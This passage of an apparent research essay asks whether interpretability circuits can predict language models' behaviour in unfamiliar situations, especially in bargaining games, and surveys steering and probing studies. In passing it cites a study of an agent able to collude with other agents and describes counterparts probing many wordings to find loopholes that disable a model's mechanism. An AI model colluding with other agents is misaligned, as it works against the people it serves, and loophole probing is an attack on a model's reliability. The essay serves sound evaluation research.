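The circuits quickly become less useful as the certified region grows. When the researchers raised ε to 0.05 for the digits, the certified circuits kept an average of 28.75 of the model's 31 neurons. The full model always passes certification because it matches itself everywhere, but certifying it doesn't help explain how the model works.

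The method is also far from working on language models. Its largest network had 72 components, whereas Anani and colleagues searched 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. Verification is slow even for small networks, and the researchers note that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. Text is a further difficulty because words can't be varied gradually, as the brightness of a photo can. A small region around the vector for "Mary" would usually contain no other name, such as "Alice", so certifying that region would provide little evidence about new prompts.

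### Why these guarantees stop at familiar situations

| Guarantee | What varies | What stays fixed | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sample with a density ratio | How often each prompt occurs | The model, the circuit and the set of possible prompts | A limit on the mismatch rate |
| Anani and colleagues | Up to r examples in the discovery dataset | The model and the search method | Each certified component keeps its majority |
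| Hadad and colleagues, outputs | Each pixel, by up to ε | The model, the circuit and the ablation | The right class's logit stays within δ of the model's |

None of the three guarantees covers a new kind of situation. Its prompts had no chance of appearing in the old sample, so there is no finite w. It may not change the discovery dataset at all, and even if it does, a stable circuit could still fail to predict the network's behaviour there. Its inputs are also not slightly altered versions of familiar images.

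Combining the guarantees wouldn't extend them to new kinds of prompts. A stable circuit could match the model throughout a small region and on every sampled prompt, yet the two could still differ on prompts outside that region and the sampled distribution, as the bracket models of Li and colleagues did on new strings. Any guarantee that covers new situations therefore needs an assumption about what they have in common with the old ones.

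### What an assumption about causes can add

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what such an assumption does and doesn't let an observer conclude from an agent's behaviour alone. They assume that the agent acts on an internal model of cause and effect, chooses the action it expects to work best, and correctly predicts the results of its actions in the familiar setting.

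In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. We know how well each one works, and that 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure anyway. The AI then treats patients who take another drug that gives them all good blood pressure. Two internal models, A and B, fit the familiar data perfectly but predict different success rates for these patients.

| Treatment | Familiar patients | With the second drug, model A | With the second drug, model B |
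|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with model A would choose treatment 1, and one with model B would choose treatment 0. We could not determine which model the AI has from any amount of data from the familiar setting, because the data never show what the drug would do for the other 60 per cent of patients.

The data do narrow the range. Treatment 1 worked for all of the 40 per cent with good blood pressure, so its success rate with the drug must be between 40 and 100 per cent. Treatment 0 worked for half of them, so its rate must be between 20 and 80 per cent. These ranges overlap, so we can't rule out either treatment. If 90 per cent of patients had good blood pressure to begin with, each range would be only 10 points wide and might well settle the question.

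Even these ranges depend on knowing that the drug changes only blood pressure. The AI can reach a definite forecast by also assuming that patients who get good blood pressure from the drug respond just like those who already had it. It will then predict that treatment 1 works every time and treatment 0 half the time, so it will choose treatment 1. This forecast is right for model A and wrong for model B, and we can't tell from the familiar data whether to make the assumption.

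### The same idea applied to a circuit

For circuits, an assumption about what stays the same could rescue the density-ratio bound by applying it to something inside the model instead of to the prompts. Let s be an internal variable, such as the position signal in IOI, and let m(s) be the chance of a mismatch when the variable has the value s. Suppose that m(s) is the same in both settings, and that no value of s is more than w times as common in the new one. Then

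new mismatch rate = Σ_s Q(s) · m(s) ≤ w · Σ_s P(s) · m(s) = w · old mismatch rate

In an invented example, the correct name comes first in 50 per cent of the old prompts and 90 per cent of the prompts in a new template. None of the new prompts could have occurred in the old set, but the old set included both name positions, so w calculated from position alone is only 1.8 (90/50). With that value, an old mismatch rate of 0.3 per cent would give a new rate of at most 0.54 per cent.

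The bound depends on m(s) staying the same, and for IOI there are good reasons to doubt that it does. The match between circuit and model also depended on repeated names and on the object, and s, the position of the right name, captures neither. Adding repetitions and objects to s would make the assumption more plausible, but each addition also makes it more likely that a new prompt has a value of s that never occurred before, in which case there is again no bound.

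She can at least test the assumption on the templates she has by measuring m(s) on some of them and checking whether it holds on the rest. A clear failure would show that s leaves out something important. Success on several templates would make the assumption more believable for the next one but wouldn't prove it.

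## What can a mechanism checked in familiar negotiations show about an unfamiliar one?

Negotiators often have to predict what the other side would do in a situation that both sides want to avoid. If a union threatens to strike and the employer gives in, nobody finds out whether the union would have gone on strike. When a negotiator is a language model, researchers can look inside it for a mechanism that would make it carry out the threat. But they will have studied that mechanism in other negotiations, so they still have to show that it would determine what the model does in this one.

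### Threats that leave no record

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, separates two kinds of threat. A shop that threatens to cut its prices if a competitor does may only be announcing what it would want to do anyway. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents would rather not strike, even after the employer refuses. It still gains by binding itself to strike, because the employer is more likely to give in when a strike is certain to follow a refusal, and if the employer gives in, the union doesn't have to strike.

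The ultimatum game shows how this affects the evidence. A proposer offers a responder part of 10 units. If the responder accepts, they divide the units as proposed, and if he rejects, both get nothing. Suppose a responder would reject any offer below 4, and proposers know this. They all offer 4 and he always accepts, so the record of a thousand games contains no rejections. A responder who would have accepted any offer leaves the same record if proposers wrongly believe he would reject offers below 4.

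In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, the economist Reinhard Selten explains that he introduced "perfect" equilibria to rule out irrational behaviour on "unreached subgames". A subgame is whatever remains of a game from some point on, and it is unreached if play never gets to that point. Academia Europaea's summary of his work, *Reinhard Selten*, describes ruling out this behaviour as excluding threats that are not credible. For example, once a proposer has offered 1, the responder gets 1 by accepting and 0 by rejecting. If he cares only about units, he accepts, so his threat to reject is not credible.

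Real responders often don't maximise their own gain. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) recounts that people in the first ultimatum experiments, in 1982, did not accept every positive offer. Language models also tend to reject low offers unless instructed to maximise their own gain, though this varies with the model and the prompt. An observer therefore can't predict what such a responder would do from incentives alone, and needs evidence about the responder itself.

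Language models have already produced records with this kind of gap. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four models play the prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. The three larger models cooperated in every round against copies of themselves and against one another, so those games gave no evidence of how they respond to defection. When their partner was Llama-3-8B, which defects almost every time, they soon defected too.

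Researchers can fill gaps like this one by running the model on an offer of 1 or against a partner who defects, which they can't do with a government. But they have to know which details of the real situation to put in the prompt, and an unfamiliar negotiation may differ in a way nobody thought to include.

Schelling suggests that a threatener can also create a record by splitting a large threat into small ones and carrying out the first few. The observer then has evidence that the threatener will impose small penalties, but has to assume the same of a large one.

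### How sure the other side has to be

A proposer doesn't need certainty about a threat to take it seriously. Suppose she expects the responder to accept 4, which leaves her with 6. If she offers 1 instead, she keeps 9 unless he rejects it, which he does with probability q. Offering 4 is at least as good on average if

6 ≥ 9 · (1 − q), so q ≥ 1/3

For an offer of x below 4, the same calculation gives a threshold of (4 − x)/(10 − x), which is 1/4 for an offer of 2 and 1/7 for an offer of 3. She needs a separate estimate of q for each offer she might make, because the responder may be less likely to reject 3 than 1.

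Promises usually require more confidence. Suppose that one party asks another to pay 10 now and promises 15 in return. If the first party keeps the promise with probability p and otherwise returns nothing, paying is worthwhile on average if

15 · p ≥ 10, so p ≥ 2/3

Schelling notes that companies benefit from the legal "right to be sued" because it lets them make promises that others can rely on. If no court can enforce an AI agent's promises, others need evidence about the agent before relying on those promises.

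Suppose that researchers have found a circuit that appears to make a model reject unfair offers, and that the model rejected 190 of 200 offers of 1 in familiar games. To turn this into a value of q for a new negotiation, the proposer needs three numbers:

q = s · r + (1 − s) · b

Here r is the rejection rate when the circuit works as usual, b is the rejection rate when it doesn't, and s is the probability that it will work as usual in the new negotiation. In the familiar games, r is 0.95. If b is 0, the proposer prefers offering 4 only if s is at least 0.35. For the promise, with the same r and b, s has to be at least 0.70.

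Additional familiar games can't make up for a low s. Even if the model had rejected all of a million offers, s would still need to be at least 0.33 in the first case and 0.67 in the second. The familiar games provide no direct estimate of s or b. If the model would reject half of all low offers even without the circuit, the proposer should offer 4 whatever s is.

This step lacks support. A researcher might argue that s is high because the circuit has passed transfer tests on other wordings, or because its algorithm does not seem to depend on anything that has changed. Both are reasons to raise s, but neither determines its value. A mechanism that was inactive in every familiar game could also affect the new one, as the first-symbol check did in the bracket models.

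### When the counterpart chooses the situation

The calculation above assumes the new negotiation arose by chance. But a counterpart who benefits when the mechanism fails may be able to choose the negotiation, or at least its wording and timing.

Suppose four kinds of deal are equally common, and an agent keeps 95 per cent of its promises in three of them and none in the fourth. Its average reliability is 71 per cent, above the 2/3 threshold, so someone who always pays gains about 0.7 per deal on average when the kinds come up at random. If the agent's owner offers only the fourth kind, the payer loses 10 every time. The density-ratio bound doesn't help here because it exceeds 100 per cent. When the other side picks the deal, the payer needs to know how reliable the agent is in the worst kind on offer.

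The responder in the ultimatum game has the same problem. Schelling describes how negotiators release an opponent from a commitment by persuading him that it doesn't apply, or by making its terms so ambiguous that nobody can tell whether he has kept it. For example, a proposer might call her offer of 1 a first instalment. Schelling warns that any loophole the threatened party can see makes a threat less credible. In a language model, any wording that fails to engage the mechanism is a loophole, and the developers may not know about it. A counterpart with her own copy of the model could look for one by trying thousands of wordings before the negotiation starts.

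### Agents that read each other's code

If both sides could read each other's programs, they might not need a record of past behaviour. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies agents that read each other's programs before choosing whether to cooperate. Each agent searches for a mathematical proof, at most k characters long, about what the other will do.

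An agent called DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation") cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other agent will cooperate with it. If its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates. This holds even for opponents it has never met, because DUPOC relies on a proof about the opponent's program rather than a sample of the opponent's behaviour.

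Another agent, CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection"), searches for a proof of up to k characters that the other agent will defect, and cooperates unless it finds one. Against an agent that always defects, the result depends on k. If k is 10, CUPOD cooperates, because ten characters are too few for the proof. If k is a billion, it finds the proof and defects. An observer of a neural network also needs a default for when there isn't enough evidence to decide, and someone considering paying 10 for a promise would be wise to default to not paying.

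The outcome can be hard to foresee even with full access to the code. Two CUPODs with a large enough k defect against each other, although both cooperate by default. This follows from Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement. Here a proof that the agents defect would make them defect, so such a proof exists and both agents find it. The same reasoning leads two DUPOCs to cooperate.

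These agents' proofs concern the whole program, but a circuit leaves out most of the network, and researchers have checked that it matches the model only on samples or small regions of inputs. Someone who reads a circuit can therefore at best assign a probability to what the model will do. The results of Critch and colleagues also imply that an accurate account of one agent may not be enough to predict a negotiation, because the outcome depends on how the two agents respond to each other.

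### What researchers have found inside models that play bargaining games

Most recent studies look for a direction or a set of features inside a model and then steer the model by adding to its activations while it runs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did this for the prisoner's dilemma. They read the residual stream of Llama-3-8B after each of its 32 layers as if that layer were the last one, and compared the scores for "Cooperate" and "Defect". "Defect" scored higher in the early and middle layers. The probability of cooperation rose to 95 per cent near the end, then fell to 39 per cent at the final layer.

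They also found a direction that controls the choice. By setting its strength at one position in layer 22, they could move the probability of cooperation anywhere from 0 to 93 per cent. They call the mechanism a circuit, but they did not isolate a set of components and check that it reproduces the behaviour on its own. Ablating the five attention heads that attend most to the opponent's past moves barely changed the choice.

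The final readings were 39 per cent cooperation for Llama-3-8B, 82 per cent for Llama-3-70B and 59 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B. Llama-3-70B had the most cooperative reading but almost always defected when it reasoned step by step. This result contradicts the paper's own claim that the models' behaviour under step-by-step reasoning follows the same order as the readings.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, began with the dictator game, in which one player divides money with another who has no say. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that it was either "generous" or "selfish" and used sparse autoencoders to find 2,048 features that differed between the two prompts. The model gave away an average of 49 per cent of the money under the generous prompt and 22 per cent under the selfish one.

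The researchers combined some of these features into a steering direction and applied it unchanged to other games. In the trust game, where a player invests money with a partner who may return some of it, the average investment was 16 per cent of the player's money. Steering towards generosity raised it to 43 per cent, and steering away lowered it to 3 per cent. In the ultimatum game, the direction affected both the model's offers and the lowest offer it would accept. The direction had almost no effect on three arithmetic puzzles, so it doesn't simply raise every number.

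The result for responders also shows that it can be hard to predict behaviour from a feature's label. Features connected with altruism might lead a responder to accept less so that the proposer can keep more, or to insist on more out of fairness. Steering towards generosity seems to have raised the lowest offer responders would accept, but the researchers had to run the experiment to learn this.

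In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) obtained an altruism direction for Qwen 2.5-7B from its answers to moral dilemmas, then used it to steer the model in six games. Steering toward altruism raised the average gift in the dictator game from $15 to as much as $55. Steering away from altruism had weaker effects and, when strong, unexpectedly increased offers in the dictator and ultimatum games.

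Their forgiveness direction was even less reliable. In several games, including one where a player can pay to punish another, steering with it made the model's answers sound more forgiving but its choices less forgiving. In the trust game, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent smaller amounts. A researcher who checked the direction only against what the model wrote would have wrongly predicted more forgiving choices.

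In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) gave four models all 144 games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes from 1 to 4. They trained linear classifiers on the models' activations in some games and tested them on the rest. The classifiers could tell which action the model's own payoffs favoured, and distinguished between its choices with an AUC-ROC of 0.79 to 0.87, but they identified the opponent's incentive no better than chance.

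Two of the four models were versions of Qwen2.5 before and after it was trained to follow instructions, and they made almost identical choices. When the internal signal of the incentive was stronger, the later version chose the action that game theory recommends about 5 percentage points more often, even after the researchers controlled for the size of the actual incentive. The earlier version showed no reliable link between the signal and its choices. Two models can therefore behave alike in familiar games while using the same information differently.

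These forecasts can only be made at run time, because the classifiers need the model's activations on each new game. The held-out games were also of a familiar kind, with the same wording and payoff scale, and two players.

Other studies use similar designs:

- *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) trained classifiers to read a model's beliefs about its opponent's strategy. The researchers collected 4,000 plays of repeated games and set aside 20 per cent of them for testing, so the test covered new plays of the same games.
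- *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) followed a model's view of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Once the view had settled, the model rarely revised it, even when this led to worse decisions.
- *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) steered small models with single features in almost 300,000 three-turn prisoner's dilemmas per model.
- *MetaSteer* (2026) applied one fixed intervention to dictator and ultimatum games, on the grounds that success in generating text may not carry over to interactive decisions.
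- *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) used the choice that matters most here. Its agents receive part of 100 tokens and answer "Accept" or "Reject". The design compares neutral agents with agents that a prompt or steering has changed.

*A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) is unusual because the researchers specified a steering test in advance. They studied an agent that could collude with others over a long series of decisions, and found that how the situation was framed affected its behaviour. They could distinguish the framings inside the model, so steering along the difference between them should have changed the decision. It didn't, although steering along another direction did. The researchers infer that framing works through what builds up in the conversation, not through one direction at the moment of choice. If so, a test of single decisions could miss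 whatever controls a long negotiation.

| Study | Games | What the researchers did inside the model | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lekeas and Stamatopoulos | Prisoner's dilemma | Read and steered a direction | Labels, payoffs and other games |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Dictator | Patched and steered features | Ultimatum, trust and public goods games |
| Sun and Zhang | None (moral dilemmas) | Steered directions for traits | Dictator, ultimatum and other games |
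| Ferraz and colleagues | 144 two-player games | Read and steered the incentive | Other games from the same 144 |
| *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* | Repeated games | Read beliefs about the opponent | Other plays of the same games |
| *A Push Down the Mountain* | Collusion | Steered a direction chosen in advance | Other episodes |

A search for 2025 and 2026 studies found none that used a mechanism to predict an unaltered model's choices in a held-out kind of game before running the model on it, though such a study may exist. The steering experiments do cross from one game to another, but they show that researchers can change a model's choices in the second game, not what it would have chosen without steering.

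### A rejection circuit under four kinds of shift

No published result tests the supposed "reject unfair offers" circuit directly. Results about other behaviours still suggest where it might fail.

A circuit found on prompts with words such as "offer" and "reject" may depend on those words. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed the name of the prisoner's dilemma from their prompts, and the three larger models still cooperated every time. But when they also relabelled the actions "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between 36 and 52 per cent. In Llama-3-8B, the late rise towards cooperation disappeared. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for strategic skill. A model that recognised well-known games solved only 34 per cent of unnamed games with two actions per player, 18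 per cent with three and 2 per cent with five.

A forecast based on a model's internals can also miss a change in its behaviour. When the researchers in the prisoner's dilemma study presented the game as a neutral task, the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, went from cooperating 2 per cent of the time to 100 per cent (if it always took its top-scoring action), but the readings from its layers stayed the same. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompts for the readings asked the model to reason step by step and those for the choices didn't.

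Several rules can fit the familiar games but differ when the stakes change. A responder who rejects offers below 4 out of 10 may be applying a minimum of 4 units or a minimum of 40 per cent. If the total rises to 100 and the proposer offers 10, he accepts under the first rule and rejects under the second. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that doubling every payoff and adding 1 hardly affected the larger models' cooperation, but this is a small change. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that the size of the payoffs does matter, and cites a study of people, *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*.

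With more than two parties, it is unclear which offers the circuit should classify as unfair. If three people divide 10 units equally, each gets 3⅓, so a responder with a minimum of 4 would reject an equal split. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies whether language models in a group game about a shared risk respond to the size of the risk and to the other players, or mostly follow fixed habits. It argues for varying the environment systematically instead of inferring an agent's policy from one setting. It doesn't examine a rejection mechanism, and the internal studies described above mostly concern two players.

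A counterpart who threatens back changes how much the responder loses by rejecting an offer. Suppose the proposer offers 1 and adds that she will take 5 units from the responder if he refuses. Rejecting would now leave him 6 units worse off than accepting, instead of 1. The circuit may respond only to the unfairness of the split, in which case the model would still reject. Or another mechanism that weighs losses may take over. To judge whether the proposer would carry out her threat, the model also has to take her incentives into account. Ferraz and colleagues could not read this information from their models' activations, though it could still be there in a form that their linear classifiers miss. The punishment game of Sun and Zhang is the closest published case, and there the model's choices moved in the opposite direction from what the label on the direction would predict.

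Commitment makes this shift particularly important. Schelling points out that someone who is already committed can't be deterred by a threat, and that both sides lose if the threatener has also committed herself. A proposer has no reason to threaten the model if she knows the circuit makes it reject every unfair offer, but she does if threats can switch the circuit off.

### A test that would count

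To show that a mechanism helps predict a model's choices in unfamiliar negotiations, researchers would have to commit to forecasts before seeing those choices. They would also have to test the forecasts on kinds of game they didn't choose themselves. One possible design has five steps.

1. The researchers study the model in a fixed set of familiar games, such as two-party ultimatum games over 10 units in many wordings. They may use any method to find the mechanism.
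2. They write down a procedure that turns the description of any new game into a probability of rejection for each offer. The procedure can use what they learned about the mechanism but not the model's activations on the new game.
3. A separate team reads the procedure and chooses new kinds of game on which it expects the forecasts to fail. For each kind, it writes a generator that produces many prompts at random, so that one freak prompt can't decide the result.
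4. The researchers apply their procedure and deposit the forecasts. Only then does anyone run the model on those games for the test.
5. Other forecasters do the same using only the model's behaviour in the familiar games. Everyone reports the error for each kind of game, including the worst.

The team in step 3 needs an incentive to find failures. The test would be harder still if the team could search with its own copy of the model, as a real counterpart might. The team could also draw on *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), which generates threats against bargaining agents in both subtle and aggressive tones. As a control, it includes threats to do something pointless, such as printing and burning copies of the Mona Lisa.

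The behavioural forecasts in step 5 matter because forecasts based on a mechanism could be accurate but no better than forecasts made without it. A simple rule, such as "the model rejects any offer below 40 per cent", might do as well. A stronger competitor is the method in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026), which forecasts how agents will respond to offers after seeing a few of their games. It was trained on 13 agents built on leading language models and tested on agents it hadn't seen. In negotiation, adding the internal states of a second language model that had read the game improved its predictions by 4.9 percentage points. Researchers could use this method without access to the agent's network, because the internal states come from the second model. The method would need adapting for the proposed test, because it holds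 out agents rather than kinds of game.

The two versions of Qwen2.5 would be good subjects. They choose almost identically in familiar games, so a forecaster who sees only that behaviour has to make almost the same predictions for both. If their choices diverge in some held-out kind of game, and the researchers had predicted how, the mechanism must have supplied information that the familiar behaviour did not.

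The results would also give the missing number s a better basis. What matters is how many kinds of game the test includes, since a thousand prompts of one kind are still evidence about only one kind. Suppose that the kinds come from a random draw and that the mechanism works as usual in every one tested. If s were only 1/3, the chance of three successes in a row would be under 4 per cent, so three kinds would be enough to support the proposer's threshold with 95 per cent confidence. The threshold for the promise is 2/3, which takes eight kinds. (Both figures assume an r of 1 and a b of 0.)

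This calculation doesn't hold if an opposing team picks the kinds of negotiation, because the successes are then not a random sample. Passing would still be more impressive than passing on a random sample, since the opposing team was trying to make the forecasts fail. But a later counterpart might search harder or have more at stake, and could find a kind of negotiation that team had missed.
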